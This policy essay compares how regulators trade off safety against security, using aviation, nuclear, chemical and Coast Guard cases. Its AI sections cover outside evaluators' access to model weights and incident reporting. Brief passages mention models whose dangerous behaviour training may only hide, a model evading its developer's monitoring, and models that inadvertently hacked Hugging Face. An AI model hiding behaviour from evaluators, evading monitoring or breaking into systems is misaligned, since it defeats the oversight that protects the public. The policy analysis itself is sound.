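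France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report on the Germanwings crash in March 2016. It acknowledged that a door built to keep attackers out had kept the captain from reaching the controls, but none of its 11 recommendations was to change the lock. Most concerned pilots' mental health, including closer medical follow-up of pilots with a psychiatric history, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and some protection for pilots who would lose their income if they admitted to being ill. Lubitz, the co-pilot, had hidden an illness from the airline. It was sensible to focus on pilots' health, since any lock that lets a captain overrule a hostile co-pilot might also let in a hijacker who has the captain's code.

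The quicker response to the danger created by the secure cockpit door was to make sure that nobody was alone behind it. American airlines already sent a flight attendant in when one pilot left. Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that European airlines always keep two authorised people in the cockpit. In 2016 it relaxed the advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the practice. They argued that it created a new security risk, because the door stayed open longer and more predictably while people changed places, which gave an attacker in the cabin a better chance.

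A joint regulator probably would not have chosen a different door, because the FAA was responsible for both safety and security when it wrote the American rule. The TSA did not take over its security work until the following month. After September 2001 regulators were focused on attackers in the cabin, and having both jobs in one agency did not lead the FAA to consider that a pilot might be dangerous.

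### Laptops in the hold

On 21 March 2017 the TSA told airlines flying to the United States from ten airports in the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey to keep electronic devices larger than a smartphone out of the cabin. Officials feared bombs hidden in laptops, like the one that had blown a hole in an airliner over Somalia a year earlier. A bomber in the cabin can place the device against the aircraft's wall and choose when to set it off. This is much harder when the device is in the hold, and checked bags also go through explosives scanners.

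Passengers' laptops, however, contain lithium batteries, which can overheat and catch fire by accident. In the cabin, the crew can see the smoke and cool the battery with water. In the hold, nobody can reach the battery, and the gas used to put out ordinary fires may not stop one cell from heating the next. ICAO had already banned bulk shipments of lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft in April 2016. In April 2017, EASA responded to the electronics ban by recommending that devices travel in the cabin wherever possible and that passengers completely switch off any that had to go in the hold.

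How much this mattered depended on how many flights the ban covered. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one laptop in ten million catches fire during a flight, and that the ban moves 200 laptops into the hold of each aircraft. One flight in 50,000 would then have a battery fire in the hold. The American ban affected about 50 flights a day, so there would be about one fire every 1,000 days. In May 2017 the government was considering extending the ban to flights from Europe, of which there were nearly 400 a day, and those flights would have about one fire every four months. A security agency that tried the measure on a few routes could easily have seen no fires and concluded that it was safe to expand.

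In June 2017 the Department of Homeland Security instead required tighter screening at about 280 airports that served the United States, and by late July it had lifted the ban at all ten airports it had originally covered. Tighter screening addressed the risks of both bombs and battery fires, because devices that passed could stay in the cabin. Some of the clearest evidence on fires came later, in October 2017, when the FAA reported tests to ICAO in which an overheating laptop, packed in a suitcase beside a can of dry shampoo, made the can explode in under a minute.

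The TSA had a duty to consult the FAA, but it isn't clear how much the FAA's advice influenced the March order. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had combined safety work with security rule-drafting and inspection since 2014, yet Britain announced a similar ban for flights from six countries on the same day. Ministers made that decision in response to intelligence. A joint regulator in that position can warn about fires sooner, but it cannot overrule a minister who believes that an attack is close.

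### Oxygen in the lavatories

The FAA dealt with a similar conflict almost entirely by itself in 2011. Airliner lavatories had chemical oxygen generators, which supply the drop-down masks and become very hot when running. The FAA concluded that someone behind a locked lavatory door could misuse one to attack the aircraft. It ordered U.S. airlines to disable them, and by early March they had done so on about 6,000 aircraft.

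Anyone in a lavatory when the cabin lost pressure would now have no mask, while passengers in their seats would have one within seconds. At cruising altitude, a person without a mask may have less than a minute to think and act. The FAA relied on pilots to descend quickly and on cabin crew to check the lavatories. It judged this small added risk better than leaving the generators in place. In 2012 it ordered airlines to restore the oxygen, with a more secure design, within about three years.

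By then the FAA had not regulated aviation security for nine years. It could act because it still controlled airworthiness, and it used the same kind of order it would use for a cracked wing. A joint regulator would probably have done the same, since the FAA already had to consider both the risk of an attack and the risk to a passenger without a mask. A single body can recognize such a conflict and still have no quick way to resolve it. Passengers went without lavatory oxygen for years because engineers needed time to design and install something better.

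### Position broadcasts and the Washington collision

Since January 2020, US rules have required aircraft in the busiest airspace to broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out. Pilots with a receiver, called ADS-B In, can see these aircraft on a display. People on the ground can also pick up the signals with cheap equipment, so the rules allow military aircraft to stop broadcasting on sensitive government missions.

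On 29 January 2025 an army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that this did not contribute to the collision, as its chairwoman explained to Congress (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The controller could already see the helicopter on radar, and the jet lacked the equipment to receive a broadcast (ADS-B In).

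The security exemption does not fully explain why the helicopter was not broadcasting. The army considered the flight sensitive because of its route and landing sites, although its purpose was a pilot's annual evaluation. The army also told crews not to change the transponder's mode in flight because they would have to look away from the view outside, although the change took just two button presses. This crew apparently made the change about eight minutes before the collision, to make the helicopter visible in the busy airspace ahead, but the equipment did not broadcast because its settings were wrong. They had probably been wrong since the army installed the unit in April 2023.

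Investigators then found incorrect settings on several other helicopters in the battalion. The army had no regular check that would have caught them, and the exemption probably made the fault easier to miss. When an aircraft is allowed to fly without broadcasting, nobody outside it can tell whether the crew has switched the broadcast off or the transmitter doesn't work.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) mainly criticized how the FAA and the army had designed the airspace and managed its risks. The FAA had placed a helicopter route so close to the approach to one runway that a helicopter at the permitted height could pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. Controllers relied on pilots to see and avoid each other, at night and against the lights of the city.

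Broadcasting could still help prevent a future collision. The jet's warning system alerted its crew about 19 seconds before impact but did not indicate where the helicopter was. In an NTSB simulation, a system using ADS-B In gave spoken warnings with the helicopter's direction and distance 59 and 35 seconds before impact. Such systems work best when every aircraft broadcasts. The NTSB had urged wider use of ADS-B In receivers for years, but in November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied that the existing requirements were adequate. The FAA made that judgement as a safety regulator, and security played no part in it.

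Congress has since argued mainly over who may excuse military aircraft from broadcasting. The defence act for 2026 generally required military training flights near Washington to broadcast. But according to Flying, the act let the secretaries of defence and transport waive the requirement for national security or if they judged that commercial flights were not at risk, and the NTSB strongly opposed these provisions. In November 2026, leaders of the transport committees agreed to require ADS-B In on aircraft that already have ADS-B Out, but the rules for the military were still being negotiated (Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

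The armed services committees joined a final agreement on 7 December, which Congress still has to pass. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) sets out the terms. Routine and proficiency flights would no longer count as sensitive missions, so the helicopter's evaluation flight would apparently have had to broadcast. The FAA would review the exceptions every year, auditors would check how agencies used them, and a new office would coordinate between the FAA and the military.

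Merging the FAA and the TSA would not have done any of this, because neither agency controls how the army protects its flights and the exemption was already in the aviation rules. The agreement instead makes specific people responsible for noticing when an exception has become too broad.

### The laser at El Paso

A year after the collision, the FAA and the military clashed over a security measure that could endanger airliners. On 11 February 2026 the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, and said it would stay closed for ten days. It reopened within hours, after airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures and some medical flights had changed course. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the government had dealt with an incursion by Mexican drug cartel drones.

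Three people familiar with the events gave the Associated Press a different account. The Pentagon wanted to test a laser that shoots down drones, and the FAA wanted to be sure that it would not endanger airliners. They had planned to meet later in the month, but the Pentagon did not want to wait, and the FAA closed the airspace (Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*).

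The FAA apparently could not stop the use of the laser, so it used its authority over aircraft to keep them away. That protected passengers from the beam but stranded travellers and diverted patients. A regulator that cannot veto a hazard may have to impose a much larger restriction on everyone else.

It happened again two weeks later, when the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The FAA closed a smaller area this time, and no commercial flights were affected. *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (OPB, 2026) also reported that the border agency itself had fired the laser in the first incident, without hitting anything. If so, the agency's officials seem to have had the same duty to consult the FAA as the TSA does. The military must formally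 notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in American airspace, but notification doesn't give the FAA a right to refuse, and it may come too late for anyone to assess the danger.

Two Democratic members of the House blamed the White House for adding language to the defence act that they said let the Pentagon act recklessly in public airspace. The Republican chairman of the aviation subcommittee called for better communication (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In March the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the laser together in New Mexico to address the FAA's safety concerns (Ding, 2026). On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that, with proper controls, the system posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft.

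The agencies finished the assessment less than two months after the first closure, and they could have done it before anyone fired the laser near an airport. They settled the technical question without a merger, once they had looked at the same tests. A joint aviation regulator would have had the same dispute with the Pentagon, because it would not command the armed forces either. The FAA needed either a right to see the evidence first or an official above both agencies who would make the Pentagon wait. Public accounts still do not fully explain the decision. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico was trying to make the Pentagon report on how it had coordinated with the other agencies (Lopez (2026), in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport closure*).

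### Outside evaluators and the security of model weights

AI developers face a version of the locked-door problem. Outside evaluators need extensive access to a model to find dangerous behaviour, but everyone given that access is another person whom a thief could bribe, deceive or hack. Evaluators who can only send the model questions have to rely on its answers, which may be misleading. They have a better chance of finding out whether training has removed a dangerous behaviour or only hidden it if they can also examine the model's internal signals or retrain it slightly.

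| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What a thief could get through the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the model | How it answers, and whether jailbreaks work | Little that a paying customer could not get |
| Use without the developer's filters, with the model's written reasoning visible | What it can do when nothing blocks it, and sometimes why it does it | Dangerous answers, and material for imitating the model |
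| Internal signals and retraining, on the developer's computers | Whether a behaviour is hidden and how easily it returns | Research secrets, and possibly a route to the weights |
| A copy of the weights | Almost anything the evaluator has the skill and computers to test | The model itself |

Two leading American developers widened such access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

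OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The added risk of theft depends on how many people already have the same access. If 500 employees can reach a sensitive system and each person with access is equally likely to be compromised, adding six outside evaluators raises the risk by about 1 per cent. If the developer has cut the number of employees with access to 20, the same six raise it by 30 per cent. A developer that has worked hard to limit access therefore has a stronger argument for keeping evaluators out. Evaluators may also be more likely to be targeted than employees. METR works with both companies, so someone who wanted the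 secrets of both would have a particular reason to target its staff.

Careful design can reduce the conflict. Evaluators can work on the developer's computers, where they can test the weights without being able to take them. If the weights take up a terabyte and the system lets out no more than ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them and might be noticed long before then. An evaluator's results would easily fit within the limit. The developer can also vet evaluators as it vets its own staff and record what they do. These measures can make safety testing less effective, since evaluators may work more slowly and may hesitate to follow up an odd result when the company they are examining is watching every command.

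For now, each developer decides both how much evaluators may see and how tightly to guard the weights. This settles conflicts quickly, as a single regulator might, but the developer is not neutral. Theft of the weights would hurt it directly, whereas much of the harm from an undetected dangerous behaviour would fall on other people. It may also prefer that outsiders not find embarrassing faults, and security gives it a respectable reason to refuse them access. A regulator that could inspect the security arrangements itself could better judge whether a refusal was justified. However, it would need staff who can tell a real risk of theft from a pretext, and giving them access would add to that risk.

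## Secrecy, incident reporting and investigation

Safety and security conflict over how widely to share information, including how much of a model an outside evaluator may see. Safety improves when people tell others about mistakes and faults so that others can avoid them, whereas security usually depends on limiting knowledge of weaknesses to a few people. A joint regulator has to both share and restrict information, sometimes when handling the same document.

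### How a safety study can help an attacker

An IAEA expert group wrote in 2010 that safety staff at nuclear plants customarily share reports of failures and errors widely, while security staff share theirs only with people who need to know, partly because news of one malicious act may encourage another.

It is often unclear whether to share a document or keep it secret. A probabilistic safety analysis lists the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor and estimates how likely each one is. A safety engineer can reasonably set aside the least likely combinations, but an attacker can use the whole list to choose what to break. The group therefore wanted plants to protect the details of these analyses, even though they are safety documents. It also thought operators might sometimes need to release general security information to keep the public adequately informed.

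IAEA advisers also wrote in 2023 that publishing the general principles of how a plant is protected does no harm and may deter attackers. They thought cooperation and professional judgement could reconcile openness with confidentiality.

The time needed for repairs also affects when a security flaw can safely be published. If one of 50 plants finds a relay that sticks, it can tell everyone at once, because publicity does not make the fault more likely. If it finds a lock that opens with a magnet, publishing this warns the other 49 plants but also informs thieves. If new locks take 60 days to arrive and a thief needs a week to plan, the plants would be exposed for more than seven weeks. Telling only the other operators gives most of the benefit at much less risk, provided that none of them leaks it.

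### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA's analysts may telephone a pilot for details. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, remove anything else that identifies the pilot, and put many of the reports in a public database. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year.

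FAA rules generally prevent the agency from using these reports to punish the people who file them. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years.

The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with names included. A pilot can therefore safely report straying into restricted airspace, but not entering it on purpose.

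Information about aviation security follows nearly opposite rules. The legal category of "sensitive security information" includes screening procedures, airports' security programmes and assessments of their weaknesses. Only people with a need to know may see it, and anyone who discloses it can be fined. It is not classified, though, so an airport manager can read it without a government clearance. Congress gave the FAA the power to withhold such information in 1974, and the TSA took over most of that work after 2001.

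The officials who apply the label can also benefit from it. In 2014, staff of the House oversight committee reported that the TSA had sometimes used it to withhold embarrassing material, and at other times had released material that its own specialists wanted to protect.

### What the nuclear regulator publishes

The NRC publishes detailed reports of its safety inspections. A reader can learn which pump was faulty, for how long, and whether the commission rated the problem green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of importance. For security inspections, it publishes little more than a covering letter. The public can learn that inspectors found a problem and whether it was more serious than green, but not whether a camera had failed or a guard had left a post. Congress receives a fuller annual account, and the NRC also publishes a version of it.

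This protects plants while they fix a weakness, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the regulator is doing its job. In March 2007 the NRC received a letter alleging that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It passed the allegation to the plant's owner, which did not substantiate it. A guard then filmed colleagues asleep. In September, within days of hearing about the video from a television station, the NRC sent a special inspection team. The secrecy rules did not cause the failure to act on the letter, but so little was published about security that the public could not have discovered that failure without the publicity.

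### Chemical accident scenarios

American chemical companies had to send the EPA their first accident plans in June 1999, including the worst-case release described earlier. The EPA had intended to put the plans on the internet. The FBI and others objected that a searchable national list of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets, and in August Congress restricted access to the worst-case information.

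The rules that followed in 2000 let anyone with identification visit a federal reading room and view the scenarios for up to ten sites a month. Visitors may take notes but may not make copies. These limits make it hard to compile a national list, but they do little to stop someone who already has one plant in mind. They also discourage neighbours, few of whom will travel to a government office to learn how far a cloud of ammonia might spread.

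In 2024 the EPA put parts of the accident plans, but not the worst-case scenarios, on a searchable public website. It also adopted a rule that required companies to give safety information to people living or working nearby who asked for it. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency said it would reconsider the rule, and in April it took the website down. By then the federal chemical security programme had been defunct for nearly two years, so the government was restricting information for security reasons while no federal inspector could check security at most of these sites.

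State officials have made similar decisions. A year after the West explosion, the Texas attorney general ruled that the state could withhold companies' inventories of dangerous chemicals because the information might help terrorists, and suggested that residents ask the companies instead. But the firefighters who died at West had lacked information they needed about the fertiliser.

### When an accident may be a crime

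The IAEA advisers noted that the cause of a nuclear emergency may be unclear at first. Safety investigators and police may therefore want the same evidence for different purposes. Safety investigators need witnesses to admit mistakes and want to publish their findings quickly, while police withhold evidence so that it will stand up in court.

Under American law, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally leads air accident investigations. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that the crash may have been an intentional criminal act, the board must give "investigative priority" to the FBI, though it can continue its own investigation. Even before that decision, the board must help preserve evidence if a federal law enforcement agency tells the board that it suspects a crime.

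Congress passed this rule in 2000, after the dispute over TWA flight 800. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, minutes after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. Many witnesses described a streak of light, and chemists found traces of explosives on some of the wreckage. A bomb, a missile and a mechanical fault all seemed possible. The board led the safety investigation while the FBI ran a criminal one.

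The FBI interviewed hundreds of witnesses and at first kept the board's investigators from questioning them. The wreckage did not show the damage that a bomb or missile would have caused. Records suggested that police had used the aircraft to train a bomb-detecting dog about five weeks earlier, which could explain the explosive traces. The FBI closed its active investigation in November 1997 after finding no evidence of a crime. In August 2000 the board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a nearly empty tank, probably because of an electrical fault.

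In December 1996, eleven months before the FBI closed its case, the board urged the FAA to make explosive vapour in fuel tanks less likely. Like sprinklers at West, safer tanks would have been useful whatever had caused the disaster. Because they were separate organisations, the board and the FBI could pursue different explanations at the same time. A single body might have shared the witness statements sooner, but it could also have committed itself to one theory.

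### Who hears about an AI incident

Several jurisdictions now have rules for reporting AI incidents, but AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI each direct reports to a different kind of body.

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
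| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What stays confidential | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law | This depends partly on rules that the new office can write | Officials must protect trade secrets and security information |

The California office accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, according to the California Legislature. The office or the state attorney general can pass these reports to the governor, legislators, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports. Anonymity will be harder to achieve than in aviation, because readers may guess which company had an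 incident if only a handful train the largest models.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, called the New York deadline one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The new office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk says the office can also accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's.

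All three systems take reports of both accidents and attacks, so a developer can report an incident without first deciding which it was. But they define incidents differently. Suppose a Californian developer finds that someone has copied its model weights, and nobody has yet been hurt. If the developer has signed the European code, it must report a serious breach of this kind within five days. SB 53 covers the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so California officials might not learn of the theft until the thief had used the model and it was too late to warn other developers.

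Older industries generally report sooner. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) compares their deadlines. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, laboratories have 24 hours to tell the NIH when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and airlines must tell the NTSB of an accident immediately. The paper proposes that AI developers report incidents to one government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate the cause and order changes at every relevant developer.

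Under this proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice attack a power grid, and then caught a novice using it for that purpose, it would have to report this even if no power was lost. This gives staff a clearer test than asking whether an event might plausibly lead to serious harm. The proposal also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, as Ortega acknowledges, so the agency might have to review each case before release.

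In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The incident was hard to classify as either an accident or an attack, because OpenAI did not intend it but Hugging Face was still broken into. The American rule for air accidents would not settle who should investigate, because it depends on whether there was an intentional criminal act, and apparently no person intended this one. OpenAI published a report in August saying it could have reacted sooner. The report was useful, but in aviation the public would not have to rely on an airline's account of its own crash.

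Investigators of AI incidents can copy the computer records that show what a model did, whereas only one laboratory at a time could examine a piece of wreckage from flight 800. If a developer had to preserve those records immediately after an incident, police and safety investigators could both have them from the start. Each copy would need protection, because the records might show others how to repeat an attack.

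### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

AI developers can also discover dangerous weaknesses in other people's systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing messages, and the other applied to a reduced version of a common cipher. Anthropic published both because neither affected any system in use.

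In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that people were using. Both had found them while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government, which they consulted closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They stated that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

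The public had first heard of the discoveries three days earlier, on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House cyber office jointly stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not say which. The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Its guidance listed several encryption methods to remove, including some that websites commonly use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

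Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* how one outside cryptography specialist used the list to infer which widely used method the discovery might concern, while others passed on rumours. Attackers can read such guesses too. Ordinary companies did not know whether they had a problem. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had found no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

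Soghoian's main complaint was that the most useful technical information came from the NSA rather than the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards for cryptography. NIST published only one short statement, late on 3 December, and it did not name an algorithm. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, and feared that frightened organisations would rush their upgrades and take important systems offline.

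The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. A weakness that endangers American networks may also let the agency read foreign ones, so it could gain from a delay in fixing it. There is no public evidence that it delayed anything here, and it urged faster repairs. But if a developer's first report goes to an agency with both jobs, someone with no codebreaking role should also receive it and have a say in when to publish.

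Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) defended careful disclosure but opposed slowing research. Goldwasser won computing's Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argued that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attacks. She also argued that a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

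By the same argument, secrecy can work only for a limited time. If, for illustration, someone hostile had a 5 per cent chance each month of independently finding a withheld weakness, the chance over the seven months to the end of June 2027 would be about 30 per cent. Publishing the method now would raise it to nearly 100 per cent before most organisations could respond, so withholding it makes sense. After two years, though, the chance would be about 70 per cent, and organisations that had put off the upgrade for lack of a clear warning would still be exposed. The companies have not given a date for publishing their methods. Until they publish, most outside cryptographers cannot check whether the danger is as limited as the statements suggest.

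The incident-reporting laws seem to have played little part. A discovery made during testing, which has harmed nobody, does not obviously count as an incident under SB 53. The closest fit for such a discovery is a separate confidential channel through which large developers send California summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

### Does a joint regulator become secretive?

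Critics of joint regulators worry that the secrecy of security work will spread to safety work. Officials who release too much may help an attacker and lose their jobs, but they rarely face consequences for withholding too much. If the same people handle both safety and security documents, the least risky choice for them is to restrict everything.

In 2004 the US Energy Department office responsible for naval reactors complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website contained sensitive information about a company in Erwin, Tennessee, that made fuel for the navy. The commission then withheld nearly every document about the company's plant and a similar one in Virginia. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at Erwin. The liquid could have started a nuclear chain reaction and killed a worker. The public did not learn of the leak until the commission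 reported it to Congress more than a year later. After members of Congress objected, the commission changed the policy and released many of the documents.

Defenders of joint regulators reply that internal barriers can prevent this. The NRC's ordinary practice for power reactors supports them, since it has for years published detailed safety findings while keeping security findings separate. The FAA also published safety information for decades while it had the power to withhold security information. However, pilots trusted the reporting system only after their reports started going to another agency. Internal barriers may be enough to control what the public can read, but people reporting their own mistakes may want to report to an agency that cannot punish them.

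Separate regulators are not reliably more open. The EPA regulates chemical accidents but not plant security, yet the public can read its worst-case scenarios only in reading rooms. The pressure for secrecy at Erwin also came from outside the commission. A separate safety regulator could have received the same complaint and might have had less expertise to challenge it.

A public report could have described the Erwin leak and the danger to workers without revealing anything about naval fuel. Inspectors can make such reports easier to publish by putting security details in a separate annex from the start, with a date for reviewing whether they still need protection. An AI regulator could similarly disclose that a model had evaded its developer's monitoring, and what harm resulted, while sharing the exact method only with other developers until they had fixed the same weakness.

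## Attention, budgets and duplicate checks inside one agency or two

A joint regulator has to divide its staff and money between safety and security, and critics expect it to favour whichever task produces results that politicians can see. Two regulators have separate staffs, and each may notice problems the other has missed. But they cost more, and each may check less carefully because it relies on the other.

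### Results that nobody can see

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of the paper's examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills better than curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus gives teachers a reason to spend more time on the basics and less on everything else. The bonus affects how teachers divide their time as well as how hard they work, and the best contract may be a fixed salary with no bonus.

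Suppose a legislature judges a joint regulator by the cost of accidents in its industry. An hour of safety inspection prevents $100 of harm on average, and an hour of security inspection prevents $120. The regulator moves ten inspectors, who each work 1,500 hours a year, from security to safety. Accident losses fall by $1.5 million a year, which improves the regulator's record. Expected losses from attacks rise by $1.8 million a year, but nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen, so the increase won't appear in any record until someone attacks. The public is $300,000 a year worse off.

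Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the best reward for the measured task when the employer cannot measure the other one at all. Leaving aside errors of measurement, it is:

*reward per hour = V₁ − (V₂ × L)*

V₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, V₂ is the value of an extra hour on the other task, and L is the number of hours the other task loses for each hour the measured task gains. In the example L is 1, so the best reward is $100 − $120, or −$20, which means the legislature would do better to discourage extra safety inspections. If staff were willing to work longer, so that each extra hour on safety took only half an hour from security, the best reward would be $100 − $60, or $40. Measurement errors bring the best reward closer to zero because they make the reward depend partly on luck.

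In the paper's model of how to divide tasks between two workers, one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, for strong rewards, and the other should do those that are hardest to measure, for weaker rewards. This supports separating security staff from safety staff, but two divisions of a joint regulator would be enough if its head could not easily move people or money between them. Employers can also restrict what workers do instead of rewarding them. For a regulator, a law might set a minimum number of security inspections.

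### When the tasks help each other

The model's prediction reverses if doing one task makes the other easier. For example, an inspector who has studied how fire could spread through a plant already knows a lot about which pumps an attacker would want to disable. Suppose each extra hour on safety leads inspectors to spend an extra quarter of an hour on security, because the security work has become easier. Then L is −0.25 and the best reward is $100 + $30 = $130, which is more than the safety work is worth by itself.

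The case for a joint regulator is strongest where safety and security inspectors need the same knowledge or have to visit the same rooms, as in the American laboratory programme. It is weaker where the work has little in common, such as vetting employees and testing pressure valves, even if both tasks protect the same plant. Checking a plant's fence, for example, doesn't save any time on reading its fire plan.

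Holmstrom and Milgrom list other limits to their results. An employer cannot always separate tasks, since the same worker decides how quickly and how carefully to make goods. A regulator has the same difficulty with a locked door, which affects both fire safety and theft. The model also describes people who respond to pay, but an agency head responds to budgets, hearings and press coverage too.

Under the model, an agency responsible for both safety and security could neglect either one. The FAA seems to have neglected security before September 2001. After the attacks, politicians cared most about security, which gave agencies responsible for both a reason to neglect safety.

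### The Coast Guard after September 2001

The US Coast Guard rescues people at sea, inspects ships, maintains buoys, enforces fishing laws and guards ports. On 1 March 2003 it moved from the Department of Transportation to the new Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies.

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) studied how the White House and Congress designed the Department of Homeland Security in *Crisis Bureaucracy*. They argue that President Bush gave the department's agencies new security duties without promising them larger budgets, which forced them to take resources from their older work. They also argue that the administration wanted this effect, partly to advance domestic policies unrelated to terrorism. Their evidence includes the administration's pledge that the reorganisation would cost nothing extra and its willingness to consider adding the Nuclear Regulatory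 Commission and the FAA. Cohen and colleagues leave it to historians to decide how far officials consciously planned to weaken the older work.

The argument about motives relies on inference from the legislative record, and a president might have promised a cost-free reorganisation just to get it through Congress. The claim about resources is easier to check because the Coast Guard records how many hours its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each task. GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) compared the hours for the 2003 financial year with those before September 2001.

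| Task | Change in hours | Result in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Port and coastal security | Up more than twelvefold | GAO had no results to compare |
| Stopping migrants at sea | Up 81 per cent | Stable, but slightly below the target |
| Search and rescue | Down 22 per cent | Saved over 87 per cent of people in distress, against a target of 85 per cent |
| Enforcing domestic fishing rules | Down 26 per cent | Stable, with about 97 per cent of fishermen complying |

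These figures support the claim that security took a larger share of the Coast Guard's effort, but they don't show that more people drowned. The agency's budget had grown by 32 per cent after inflation and its total hours by 39 per cent, and much of the extra security work therefore used new boats. Search and rescue hours also depend on how many people need rescuing. Officials credited better technology, intelligence and tactics with keeping results steady, but they had little data to prove it.

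The figures also fit the multitask model poorly, because the hours grew most in port security, for which GAO had no results to assess. The Coast Guard seems to have put its effort where political concern was greatest rather than where it could best demonstrate success.

The hours leave out most of the work closest to a safety regulator's. GAO said that the Coast Guard carries out marine safety and environmental protection largely without ships, boats or aircraft. Cuéllar (2007), in *Running Aground*, doubted this explanation, since inspectors often need a boat to reach a ship. He cited figures from a senator's office in which hours fell by 43 per cent for marine safety and 64 per cent for environmental protection. But these figures cover the year to March 2003, almost all of it before the Coast Guard moved to Homeland Security. The move therefore could not have caused the fall, though the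 attacks and the new duties may have.

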